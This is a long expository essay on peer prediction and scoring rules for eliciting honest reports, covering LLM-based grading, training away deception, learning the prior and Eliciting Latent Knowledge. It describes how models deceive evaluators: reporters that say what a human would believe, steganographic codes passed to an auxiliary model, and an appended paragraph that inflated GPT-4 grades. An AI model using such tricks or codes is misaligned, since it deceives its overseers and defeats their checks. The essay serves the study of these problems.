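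The theorem includes the number of checks but not the cost of the rewards, which is reasonable when the rewards are grades or points but less so when they are money. The researchers report that a peer-grading system built on spot checks worked well over three years in a large class. Checking requires someone whose judgement the payer trusts, and there may be no such person for questions of taste or private behaviour.

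### Knowing more than the form asks

Raters usually know more than a form lets them report, and this can give them a reason to lie. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on an interdisciplinary panel who has some idea of what computer scientists will think of a proposal, but is asked only for her own opinion. If her pay depends on how well her report predicts a computer scientist's, she may do better to misreport her opinion so that the scoring formula turns it into the forecast she actually believes. Miller and colleagues compare her to a yes-man who tells his boss what he thinks the boss will think.

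Rankings avoid some of this trouble. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask raters to rank several items, and pay a rater for every pair that she and her peer order the same way. Before anyone examines the items, they are interchangeable, so the peer is equally likely to put either member of a pair first. Any evidence that then persuades the rater that one is better, however detailed, raises the chance that her peer will prefer it above one half. So paying for simple agreement works here, though it failed for single ratings, where a buyer with a bad experience still expected the next buyer to have a good one.

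The researchers prove that honesty does more than maximize a rater's average pay. If the other raters are truthful, an honest ranking gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of pay as any other ranking. Honesty is therefore best even for people who dislike risk or need a minimum score to be rehired. Raters could still all submit the same fixed ranking instead of an honest one, so the researchers propose showing each rater the items in a random order, without common labels. Then the only other strategy that pays as well as honesty is for everyone to reverse their rankings. They concede that the method would work less well if reviewers of papers could coordinate on something like the authors' institutions.

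In simulations of standard ranking models with 25 raters and 30 items, payments matched the theory's predictions. Real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi usually earned more than random rankings, though not at every level of pay. Scrambling one person's ranking step by step steadily reduced that person's average payment.

The proof assumes that a peer is more likely than not to rank any two items in their true order. Suppose instead that one rater opens the blender's case and finds a motor that will burn out within a year. She is certain that the blender is bad, but she expects 80% of the other raters, who will use it for a week, to say "good". Under the original log-score scheme, she expects −0.989 nats for an honest "bad" and −0.536 for a false "good". Reporting the most useful thing anyone has learned about the blender therefore lowers her expected score by 0.45 nats. A spot check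 would reward her honesty only if the trusted evaluator also looked at the motor.

Private knowledge may earn nothing even when it doesn't contradict the peers. Alice's and Bob's switches together determine whether the lamp on the stairs is on, but the position of one gives no information about the position of the other. A peer-prediction scheme that asks each of them what they saw therefore pays nothing for either report, true or false, whereas a market would have paid whoever spoke second. Peer prediction pays both engineers who read the same soil survey well because their reports match, though the second would earn nothing in a market.

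Miller and colleagues advise payers to ask separately about everything that might help predict a peer's report, such as a restaurant's food, decor and service. This removes the economist's reason to distort her opinion, but it doesn't help the rater who found the motor. The payer would have to think of asking about motors, and the rater would still earn nothing for answering if no other rater had opened the case. A free-text report, which a language model could now score, would at least let her mention it.

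## Scoring written reports with language models

Language models let a payer score free text in two ways. A model can read a report and fill in a form on the writer's behalf, so that an ordinary scoring rule applies. It can also act as the receiver, reading one text and assigning a probability to another.

### Filling in the form from the text

In *Elicitation GPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) use the form-filling approach to grade students' reviews of each other's homework. The instructor's review of the same homework serves as the outcome. A language model reads all the instructor's reviews for an assignment and lists the points they raise, such as whether a proof is missing its base case. It then marks each review as agreeing, disagreeing or silent on every point. The frequencies of these marks among the instructor's reviews serve as the prior probabilities. A proper scoring rule then scores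 the marks on the student's review against those on the instructor's.

The rule assumes that a student either knows the answer on a point or knows nothing about it. Suppose 20% of submissions lack the base case. A student who correctly says it is missing earns 1, and one who correctly says it is there earns 0.625. Wrongly saying it is missing earns 0.375, wrongly saying it is there earns 0, and silence earns 0.5. A student who hasn't read the homework expects 0.5 whatever she says, so she can't gain by guessing. (The paper's formula for written reports swaps the two values for wrong answers, which would make a blind "it's there" worth 0.575. The values here follow its diagram of the rule.)

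Only the final step, the arithmetic, is proper in itself. Wu and Hartline prove that an accurate report scores highest if the language model reads perfectly. Even if it doesn't, their other theorem shows that a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't score better on average than one who writes nothing. The model turns whatever she writes into a set of marks, and marks chosen without seeing the homework can't outscore the prior on average.

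A student who has done the reading has no such protection. Suppose she knows the base case is missing and writes, politely, that it "could be clearer". If the model interprets this as approval, she earns 0, whereas she would have earned 0.5 by saying nothing and 1 by being blunt. So she has a reason to learn which phrasings the model interprets correctly, and to exaggerate if it misinterprets milder ones.

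Fuller reports score higher if the extra points are on the list. A flaw that no instructor review mentions earns nothing. Wu and Hartline also generally count an instructor's silence on a point as approval, so a student can lose score for spotting an error the instructor overlooked. One version scores only the two topics with the most points, to discourage easy remarks about length or clarity.

The researchers tested the method on 59 students in three university courses. With this filter, the students' average scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the instructor's scores for their reviews. Simply asking GPT-4 for a score matched the instructor better in two courses (0.84 and 0.73) and worse in the third (0.43). But the researchers could raise GPT-4's scores by 0.10 to 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1, by adding a paragraph to each review that asked for slightly higher marks, even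 though they had warned GPT-4 about such tricks in the prompt.

The form-filling method also depends heavily on which language model reads the reports. When GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4, the correlations in two courses fell from 0.65 to 0.18 and 0.11. A follow-up, *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025), still uses a proper scoring rule but fits it to human preferences.

### Paying a review for predicting another review

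Often there is no instructor's review to use as a reference. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, apply the peer prediction of Miller and colleagues to text. A language model reads reviewer i's text xᵢ and gives a probability to the text xⱼ that another reviewer wrote about the same item. Reviewer i receives

ln P(xⱼ | xᵢ).

Leaving the baseline out of this payment doesn't change her incentives. The model computes the probability one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

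Lu and colleagues prove that a reviewer can gain at most ε by lying or putting in less effort if the other reviewer works hard and reports honestly, and the model's forecast is within ε nats of the true distribution, measured by relative entropy. The assumption about the forecast is strong for long texts, because small errors on each word can add up to more than the reward for reading carefully.

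Two reviews of a paper usually resemble each other in ways that require little reading. Both may summarise the paper, for instance, and anyone can do that from the abstract. This is the same problem as the raters who reported the colour of the blender's box. Lu and colleagues therefore propose a variant that also shows the model the abstract:

ln P(xⱼ | xᵢ, abstract).

Under this variant, a review that only repeats the abstract adds nothing to the forecast. In the researchers' model, the variant lowers the reward for a superficial review towards the reward for no effort, while preserving the reward for reading the whole paper. The researchers also have a language model rewrite every review in a standard style and remove summaries.

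They used 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, before reviewers were likely to use language models. With rewritten reviews and no abstract, replacing a review with one of a different paper lowered the average score by 20.8 nats, and deleting every other sentence lowered it by 5.1. The same changes lowered the scores of Yelp restaurant reviews by only 5.0 and 0.5 nats.

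They also replaced human reviews with machine-written ones. The table gives the average loss in nats (the two mechanisms use different scales, so their losses aren't directly comparable):

| Reviews | Model sees the abstract | Loss with GPT-3.5 review | Loss with GPT-4 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | No | 8.1 | −0.5 |
| As written | Yes | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| Rewritten | No | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| Rewritten | Yes | 9.2 | 5.4 |

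On the original texts, GPT-4's reviews scored as well as the human ones when the scoring model had not seen the abstract. When it had, both GPT models' reviews lost about the same amount. Lu and colleagues suspect style, since the two GPT models write like each other and unlike human reviewers. If so, part of the penalty was for writing style, and a language model can imitate other styles.

Rewriting removes some of that effect, but the score remains noisy. In the last row, the loss from using GPT-4 has a standard deviation of 14.7 nats. The researchers report that the losses roughly follow a bell curve, which implies that the GPT-4 review still scored better in more than a third of the individual comparisons.

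If only one reviewer finds a fatal error in a proof, her discovery doesn't help the model predict her colleague's review. The same was true of the rater who found the blender's faulty motor.

### Padding, exaggeration and omission

Lu and colleagues did little testing of deliberate manipulation. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, using peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They tried to raise scores by adding filler, rephrasing, or making opinions more positive, negative, hedged or extreme. In separate tests, they removed or corrupted information, which should lower the score.

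They compared four kinds of scorer, all of which score the report against a reference text. The most obvious is a language model that grades the report directly. GEM, a 2025 method, scores a report x by its predictive gain for a reference y, ln P(y | x) − ln P(y). In TVD-MI, another 2025 method, a language model judges whether the report and the reference describe the same item. The score is that judgment minus the same judgment for the report and an unrelated item's reference, so generic text that fits every item scores zero. The researchers' own scorer splits the references into separate claims and checks whether the report supports each one.

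| Scorer | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30 tests) | Losses of information that went unpenalised (of 37 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grading by four language models | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |
| GEM | 7 | 5 |
| TVD-MI | 0 | 15 |
| Claim-by-claim version | 0 | 3 |

TVD-MI never rewarded the tricks, but it often failed to detect missing information. A vague report can still be recognisably about the right paper, so the method gives the writer little reason to be complete. Checking claims individually fixes much of this problem.

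On medical questions, two of the direct graders scored answers written from very little context more than a standard deviation higher than the original answers. Yet the direct graders agreed best with human ratings overall, so agreement with people on ordinary texts is weak evidence of how a grader will perform once writers aim for the score.

GEM and the other two comparison methods all estimate mutual information, which garbling can't increase. But if the estimate's error is at most ε, a manipulation can still raise the score by up to 2ε. Xu and colleagues tested a fixed set of manipulations. They left for future work whether a writer or a model trained against the score might find others that work.

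### One model's answer predicts another's

Training puts far more pressure on a score than a handful of tricks does. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction both to evaluate language models and to train them. Several models answer the same question. Model s is the explainer, model j is the receiver (they call it the expert), and the answer of a third model, t, takes the place of the outcome. Writing Aₛ and Aₜ for the two answers, the explainer receives

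Σₜ Σⱼ [ln Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − ln Pⱼ(Aₜ)].

This is the receiver's predictive gain, summed over all targets and receivers. The mechanism also gives the receiver a score of ln Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) + ln Pⱼ(Aₜ). Because the score adds both terms, the receiver has no reason to spoil its first forecast to make the gain look larger. In the experiments, though, nobody trained the receivers on this score.

For each forecast, the receiver's prompt contains three earlier questions with the answers of "Alice" and "Bob", then a new question with Alice's answer. The program measures the probability that the receiver assigns to Bob's exact words, then repeats the measurement without Alice's answers as a baseline. The texts include the models' reasoning, which makes up most of the words and so largely determines the score.

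### What the theorems assume

The main theorem assumes that each model privately holds one answer, and that the models and receivers agree on the joint probabilities of those answers. A model can report its answer or garble it by reporting something computed from it instead. Under these conditions, honest answers and honest forecasts form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected reward. The proof uses the facts that the log score is proper and that garbling can't increase mutual information.

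The theorem allows ties, so a private code can score as high as honest reporting. It also excludes the box-colour problem by assuming that each model has only its own answer to report. Real models could also report many things they have in common, including popular misconceptions and stock phrases, and they might score higher by coordinating on those than by being honest.

A more capable model may know both the right answer and the mistake that others will make. Take the question of whether Philadelphia or Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. The answer is Harrisburg, but suppose 70% of the other models say Philadelphia. The receiver starts at 50% for each and expects any two models to agree 80% of the time. The well-informed explainer then expects:

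| Answer | Expected predictive gain (nats) |
|---|---|
| "Harrisburg" | −0.500 |
| "Philadelphia" | 0.054 |
| "Harrisburg, but 70% of models say Philadelphia" | 0.082 |

A report that states only the truth scores lower than one that repeats the popular mistake, but a report that states the truth with the right qualification scores highest. This requires a receiver that can interpret and use the qualification, which seems difficult for a very small model.

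Qiu and colleagues' other theorem drops the assumption that everyone agrees on the probabilities. It assumes that the models' and receivers' beliefs are independent draws from one population, and that those beliefs differ only within limits. With enough models and receivers, honesty is then within ε of the best strategy, with probability 1 − δ. The number of each must be at least

(16c/ε) × ln(c/ε + |A|/δ),

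where |A| is the number of possible answers and c measures how strongly answers are related and how far beliefs differ. For a multiple-choice question with four options, setting c = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives about 720 models and as many receivers. For texts of up to 1,023 characters, the same values give nearly 800,000. The training experiment used four models and one receiver, so the theorem doesn't explain why it worked.

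### Deceptive models and a tiny receiver

In that experiment, the researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using any correct answers. Four copies of Llama responded to each question, one of them instructed to deceive. The researchers trained the model to prefer the response with the highest peer-prediction score to the one with the lowest, using 120,000 such pairs.

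Training with a receiver of only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama, recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on scores from a language model that graded each answer directly, even when that grader had 7 billion parameters. Peer prediction had little effect on a Llama that had not been trained to deceive. The result therefore shows that this reward can help remove a trained habit of lying, but it is much weaker evidence that the reward makes a normal model more truthful.

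In a separate evaluation, Qiu and colleagues compared honest and deceptive versions of the same models. Direct graders did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold, and generally worked better as the gap widened. They liken the receiver to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, but a weak one has to rely on the witness, so a misleading witness does the weak juror more damage and gets a lower score.

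The advantage on any one question is modest. Across 36 pairings of receivers and answering models, the honest version outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. The pattern with size isn't perfectly regular, since one of the highest figures came from a receiver larger than the answering models it was paired with.

Most of these liars were instructed to give false but convincing answers, but a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback showed similar trends.

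Detecting deception was easier than recognising a correct answer. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and correctness fell from 0.19 with a receiver of 0.5 billion parameters to −0.04 with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion, so correct answers tended to score lower with the two larger receivers. For direct grading, the correlation rose from −0.02 at 0.5 billion to 0.24 at 7 billion. When averaged by subject, peer-prediction scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), hardly at all in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56).

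Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing a receiver by testing candidates on tasks with known answers. This is sensible, but it requires some of the checking that the method was meant to avoid, and a receiver that works on those tasks may fail on others.

They didn't test padding. Their score uses the raw wording of the answers and, unlike the variant that shows the model an abstract, doesn't remove shallow information, so an answer could probably score higher by imitating the target's phrasing. To check that the method did more than reward similarity to an honest majority, they mixed different families of models and used equal numbers of honest and deceptive ones. Smaller receivers still did better in both cases.

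### When the other models are wrong together

Honesty was rewarded less reliably when more of the models lied. With four Llama models and a 7-billion-parameter receiver, a single liar earned less than the honest models, but when two or more lied, the liars earned more. With a much smaller receiver of 360 million parameters, the honest models still earned more when two of the four lied, but results were mixed when three did.

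With the small receiver, the researchers also measured what one model would gain by switching to deception while the others stayed as they were. Switching generally left it worse off, even when most of the others were lying. This result is encouraging for training models one at a time, but neither it nor the two theorems cover models that learn to deceive together.

Models can give the same wrong answer without colluding, because their training data overlaps. The receiver can't tell an honest mistake they all make from knowledge they share. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are also more similar among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

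*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges share errors about as much across providers as within one, so using models from several companies may not help much. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured shared error in 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates gave less information than two independent ones would. The number of draws required by the theorem assumes that they are independent, so a payer who adds more models to reach that number may gain very little.

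## Two alignment proposals: learning the prior, and reporters that are useful to another model

Models that share an error can earn a good peer-prediction score by repeating it. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed two other ways to reward text for helping somebody predict. In "learning the prior", people read a text and then predict outcomes that are already on record. In the other proposal, which many people submitted to a 2022 contest, one AI model answers questions and earns a reward if its answers help a second model with a task. Both proposals came with arguments but no experiments.

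### A text that makes the past predictable

Suppose an organisation has millions of past questions with known answers and wants forecasts for new questions of a somewhat different kind. It could train a neural network on the old questions and run it on the new ones. But many rules fit the old answers and give different forecasts for the new questions, and which rule the network learns may depend on technicalities, such as which is easiest for the training algorithm to find. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposes using people's sense of what is plausible to choose between the rules instead.

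If there were only a little data, a person could read it all and then forecast. For larger amounts, Christiano proposes that a machine search for a text z, a few pages of background material. It might contain rules for extrapolating trends and estimates of important quantities. A person takes z as given and forecasts the old cases one at a time. The person also judges how plausible z is in itself, before seeing any data. The machine looks for the z that maximises

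ln Prior(z) + Σ ln P(y | x, z),

where x is an old question, y is its answer, and P is the probability the person gives to y after reading z. Nobody could do this for every candidate text, so a network learns to imitate the person's judgements. When the search ends, people use the winning z to forecast a random sample of the new questions. A network learns to imitate those forecasts too, and handles the rest.

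The sum in this formula is the reader's total log score, which differs from z's predictive gain only by a fixed baseline. The person is the receiver, and the search replaces the explainer.

The formula also has a Bayesian reading. By Bayes' rule,

P(z | data) = Prior(z) × P(data | z) / P(data).

The denominator doesn't depend on z. If the cases are independent once z is known, the quantity the machine maximises is the logarithm of the numerator. The z it selects is therefore the one the person would find most probable after studying all the data, which no person has time to do. Christiano also wants z to express uncertainty, for example that each infected person infects between two and three others. The first term then becomes a penalty for how far z's range of possibilities departs from the person's prior, measured by relative entropy.

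### Huskies on snow

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, restated it in 2021 as "imitative generalisation" and explained it with pictures of dogs. The people labelling the pictures know dogs but not the names of all the breeds. Every husky in the labelled pictures stands on snow, but some in the new ones stand on grass. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the labelled pictures, and so does "if the lower half of the picture is white, it's a husky". A network could easily learn the second rule. People find the first far more plausible, so it scores higher on the prior term.

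Some invented numbers show how much work the prior does. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled pictures of ten equally common breeds, and each breed always appears against its own kind of background. Without instructions, a reader gives each breed 10%. All the figures are in nats:

| Text given to the reader | Log prior | Log score on the pictures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2,303 | −2,303 |
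| A list of the correct labels | −2,303 | 0 | −2,303 |
| Descriptions of the dogs, giving the right breed 90% | −50 | −105 | −155 |
| Descriptions of the backgrounds, giving the right breed 90% | −90 | −105 | −195 |
| Descriptions of the backgrounds, giving the right breed 99% | −90 | −10 | −100 |

Without the prior term, the list of labels would score highest even though it is useless for new pictures, just as an explainer can get the maximum score by announcing the outcome. The prior term removes this advantage completely. A consistent reader finds the list exactly as probable as she would have found the labels themselves, so the list's penalty under the prior equals its gain from predicting the labels.

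The prior also makes the descriptions of the dogs beat the descriptions of the backgrounds when both are equally easy to apply. But backgrounds are probably easier to recognise than breeds. If the background descriptions let the reader assign 99% probability to the right answer, they win by 55 nats, because their advantage of about 0.095 nats is added for every picture while the prior is counted only once. With fewer than about 420 pictures, the descriptions of the dogs would still win. So more data of the old kind can make the method choose the rule that fails on grass.

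The prior also limits completeness. If the reader thinks a claim has a 1% chance of being true, including it lowers the total by 4.6 nats, so it is worth including only if it improves the forecasts of the old cases by more than that. A surprising truth that rarely mattered in the old cases may be left out, even if it matters a lot for the new questions.

### Forecasts that follow from the explanation

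One reader asked how Barnes's version differs from training an oracle (a model that only answers questions) to give forecasts with explanations. The trainers would reward the oracle for correct forecasts and penalise it for explanations that sound suspicious. The reply was that nothing would make the explanations match the reasoning behind the forecasts.

An example adapted from another reader's comment shows the difference. An army of 50 beat an army of 5, and an army of 150 beat one of 15. The next war is 50 against 10. An oracle might rely on the rule that an army wins if it is exactly ten times as large as its opponent, but give the explanation "the larger army wins". The oracle gets the full reward because its forecasts of the past wars are right and the explanation sounds sensible. But its rule gives no answer for the next war, which someone who trusted the explanation would not expect.

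In Christiano's scheme, people make forecasts from an explanation's text, so a rule affects the forecasts only if the text includes it. The explanation therefore can't misrepresent the reasoning behind the forecasts. It can still be false, because a false rule gets a high total score if people find it plausible and it fits the data.

The scheme also offers little reward for private codes in z. One commenter worried that z might fill up with patterns that help the network but mean nothing to people. Christiano replied that the network learns only to predict what a person would say, never to predict the data directly. A fact that a person couldn't read in z would therefore not improve the score. This argument depends on the network imitating people well, even on the strange texts that a search may produce, which is one reason to keep retraining it as z changes.

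### Texts that nobody can judge

A few pages can't hold everything a large network learns from millions of cases, so Christiano suggests that z could be as large as a library, with AI systems helping people use it. For example, two models might debate what z implies about a case and cite short passages for the person to read. That seems workable for a single forecast, which may depend on only a few passages.

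Judging the prior is harder because it depends on the whole library. A thousand independent claims, each 99% likely, have only a 0.004% chance of all being true. Real claims are rarely independent, and a person who reads a few at a time may miss how they interact. For example, the lamp on the stairs is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. The claims that the upstairs switch is up, that the downstairs switch is up, and that the lamp is on can't all be true, yet any two of them have a 25% chance of both being true. If the third claim is instead that the lamp is off, every pair still has a 25% chance, but so do all three together. Someone who checks claims only in pairs therefore can't tell the contradictory set from the consistent one.

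The reader who asked about the oracle also objected that people assign poor priors even to simple statements, and that this is why we need science. The reply was that there is no better standard available than the judgement of people with good AI assistance, and that science mostly improves the evidence, which the other term in the formula already covers.

That is a fair answer about which prior to use, but a search makes errors in the prior more serious. Suppose a reader's estimates of the log prior have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 nats. Among a million candidate texts, the most overrated will be overrated by about 24 nats, and a search for the highest total tends to find texts like that one. The search also exploits mistakes in how people use evidence, even if nobody intends it to. For the car owner who was terrified of oil leaks, the best-scoring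 text would understate the leak, just as the mechanic's best-paid report did.

Barnes considered making z a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. Such notes could be wrong without affecting the forecasts. If a note called the snow detector a "husky detector", the network would perform just as well on the old pictures. To catch the error, a reader would have to notice that the supposed husky detector responds to nothing resembling ears or fur, and find that implausible.

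Christiano became less optimistic too. In later comments he expected z to be about as large as the network's parameters, and wondered whether the proposal merely restates the original problem.

The commenter Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out a separate weakness in the final imitation step. Suppose the last network learns from N human forecasts and then makes 10N forecasts alone. If each answer has a 1 in 10N chance of being disastrous, there is a 90% chance that none of the first N is disastrous, and a 63% chance that at least one of the next 10N is. Christiano agreed that the method only secures good answers on average, and that rare failures need a separate remedy.

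### What the predictor knows and what people would believe

A text can be excellent for forecasting without telling people what they most want to know. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes the video so far and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show. The system then chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video also looks good if a thief covers the camera with a screen showing a recording of the diamond. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the screen somewhere in its calculations. This information about the screen is latent knowledge, which affects the model's output without appearing in it.

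The developers add a reporter, a model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would answer all of those cases correctly. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor's state implies about the diamond. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, which is when the developers need the truth. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies them.

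Christiano and colleagues considered imitative generalisation as a remedy. They hoped people could learn from z what the predictor had learned, and so label harder cases correctly. But the z that best predicts the video might describe the world in terms that don't include diamonds or thieves, such as the motion of particles. People could then forecast every frame without being able to say whether the diamond was there. The log score would not reveal the omission, because it measures only how well they forecast the video.

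### Rewarding answers that another model can use

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describe a contest for solutions to this problem. The centre, which Christiano founded, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. The largest group of prizewinners, 16 people or teams, proposed some form of reward for reporters that are useful to another AI.

The idea improves on the simpler one of rewarding reporters whose answers vary. If the camera would show the same video whether the diamond was safe or stolen, the human simulator gives the same answer in both cases and the direct translator doesn't, so rewarding variation could favor the direct translator. But a reporter could also vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video. Such random stories would be hard for another model to use, especially with limited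 computing power.

So the contestants added an auxiliary model, which receives the reporter's answers and performs a task. The reporter's reward depends on how well the auxiliary model does. In the most common version, the auxiliary model has to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. Researchers have since trained a system with this structure to explain a model's internal states. In other versions, the auxiliary model has to predict future observations, tamper with sensors, or defend sensors from tampering.

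Suppose 10% of the videos showing the diamond in place conceal a theft, and the auxiliary model must predict which ones. The human simulator always reports that the diamond is there, so its predictive gain is zero. The direct translator removes all the uncertainty, for an average gain of 0.33 nats. A reward for usefulness therefore seems to separate the two reporters.

### When a private code is more useful than the truth

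In Christiano's first scheme, the receiver imitates people, so its training doesn't push it to learn a private code. Here, developers train the auxiliary model to get as much as possible out of the answers, so it can learn whatever convention the reporter follows.

The Alignment Research Center describes two general ways this can happen. The reporter's choice of wording can carry information that isn't part of the meaning. And when people can't settle a question, the reporter can give whichever answer carries the most information. People see nothing wrong with such answers, and the auxiliary model learns what they stand for.

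A reporter can score higher by using its answers as a code than by answering honestly. A yes-or-no answer can carry up to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, if "yes" and "no" are equally common. Honest answers about the diamond carry only 0.33 nats because the diamond is usually there. A code that used the two answers equally often could therefore give the auxiliary model about twice as much information about the predictor's state. The organisers thought such codes were almost always available, and gave proposals that failed in this way honourable mentions at most.

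The prizewinning proposals were designed to block these channels. Some removed variation in wording, or limited questions to those with a few possible answers. Many also required the answers to be consistent, so a reporter couldn't make up each one independently. The reporter could then hide a message only by choosing a complete story that fits the video and all of its other answers, which could take far more computation than answering truthfully.

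The harder counterexample also assumes that the reporter has an easy way to encode information in its choice of story. The organisers admit that there may be no practical way to do this in general, but they can imagine cases where there is one. The video leaves many facts open. Developers can avoid asking about obviously irrelevant facts, but when someone may have tampered with the camera, some relevant facts are open too, including whether any tampering took place. The reporter might then use its answer about tampering as part of a code.

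These counterexamples don't show that real training would produce a code. The centre looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects a method once it finds one plausible situation where the method fails. Prize-winning proposals survived the counterexamples the organisers had listed beforehand. Experiments are needed to determine whether training would produce a consistent code more easily than honest answers, and the answer may depend on the task.

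### Useful to a person, and useful as a source of labour

Replacing the auxiliary model with a person would remove the trained code reader, but the organisers argue that it would favour the human simulator. Suppose the thief has installed the screen, and a person has to forecast whether the camera will show a diamond:

| What the reporter says | Person's forecast that the camera shows a diamond | Log score (nats) |
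|---|---|---|
| "The diamond is gone" | 5% | −3.00 |
| "The diamond is there" | 95% | −0.05 |
| "The diamond is gone, and a screen is showing a recording of it" | 95% | −0.05 |

The short true answer misleads the person about the video, while the lie gives them the right forecast. The complete true answer does as well as the lie, but only if the person can follow it. If no one understands the tampering method, the lie may be the only answer that gives the right forecast, because it lets people predict what the camera will show using their ordinary assumptions about the world.

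Another group of contestants proposed making the predictor rely on a separate model that reasons as people do. The reporter would describe the situation in human terms, the other model would work out what happens next, and the predictor would use the result. The reporter could get useful help by describing the situation accurately, which seems the natural way, but it could also invent a scene containing a computer whose output decides everything that happens next. The other model would then work on a calculation the predictor needs. The description would be extremely useful to the predictor, but it wouldn't show what had happened to the diamond.

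### What feedback on behaviour can't guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves two theorems about training an AI agent to report what it believes. In its set-up, the agent earns a point if its answer to a question matches an evaluator's best guess. An answer counts as honest if it names the possibility the agent considers most likely. An agent that gives sun a 70% chance, cloud 20% and rain 10% is honest if it says "sun", whereas under a strictly proper scoring rule it would be asked for all three probabilities.

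The first theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes that an agent can learn to predict. Suppose an evaluator is predictably wrong about 2% of the training questions. An agent that knows every answer and tells the truth scores 98%, while one that says what the evaluator will believe scores 100%. So every agent that performs optimally is dishonest on some questions. Unpredictable mistakes don't create this incentive, because the agent can't tailor its answers to them. The theorem assumes, among other technical conditions, that the agent's answer affects nothing in its environment except its reward.

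The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's feedback. The engineer is right about all the training examples but would miss subtler bugs. The agent might learn to say whether the code is correct, or whether the engineer would call it correct. Either agent would earn a perfect score in training. A training method that treats all such agents equally may produce the one that says what the engineer would believe.

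The researchers conclude from this that no training based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee an honest agent. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the dishonest agent is, and it applies only to indifferent training methods, meaning those that, for all the developers know, could produce either agent. A training algorithm may tend to find simpler or faster solutions even when all solutions get the same feedback, and that tendency might favour honesty. But the developers would need good evidence of the tendency to show that the theorem doesn't apply.

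Christiano and colleagues had already looked for such a tendency. Penalising complexity fails if the predictor represents the world so intricately that translating its representation is more complicated than simulating a person. They thought penalising computing time was more promising, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's calculations. But the human simulator can still be faster if the training questions require only easy reasoning from the video.

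In other ways, Friedl and colleagues make the problem easier than it is likely to be in practice. They assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables to describe the world, so every question has a clear meaning for both. This excludes the case where the agent's theory describes particles but has no concept of a diamond. An impossibility result is more convincing when it holds under such favourable assumptions, but these assumptions also leave open what honesty would mean for an agent with very different concepts.

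The researchers also explain why proper scoring rules aren't enough to ensure honesty. A proper scoring rule gives an agent that already wants the reward a reason to be honest while its answers are being scored. Training is supposed to shape what the agent wants, so that it remains honest later, when nobody is scoring its answers. Even applying a strictly proper rule to every training question doesn't determine what the agent will do then.

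The second theorem concerns an evaluator who grades answers, so it doesn't directly cover a reporter whose reward comes from an auxiliary model. A more general lemma in the same work applies. If two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour afterwards, a training method that is indifferent between them may produce an agent with the wrong one. "Tell the truth" and "send useful information by any convention that works" could be two such goals, if the truth were the most useful convention in every training case. The lemma doesn't rule out methods that also examine the agent's internal state. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback, but developers would then need to know whether they had read that state correctly.

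## Explanations of a model's internal states, rewarded by reconstruction

A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, which is hard for developers to examine. One approach is to have a language model describe the numbers in words, and to score the description by how well another model can recover the numbers from it.

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI scored explanations of single neurons, the small units whose responses make up a network's internal state, by how well they predicted those responses. They showed GPT-4 some passages along with how strongly one neuron in an older model, GPT-2, had responded to each word, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then guessed the neuron's responses from the description alone. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real responses. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in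 the responses that the guesses account for after the best possible rescaling, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of it. The researchers had not trained the guesser and the explainer together, so a description had to work in more or less ordinary English. The LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that the company Goodfire has since produced automated descriptions that predict how neurons behave.

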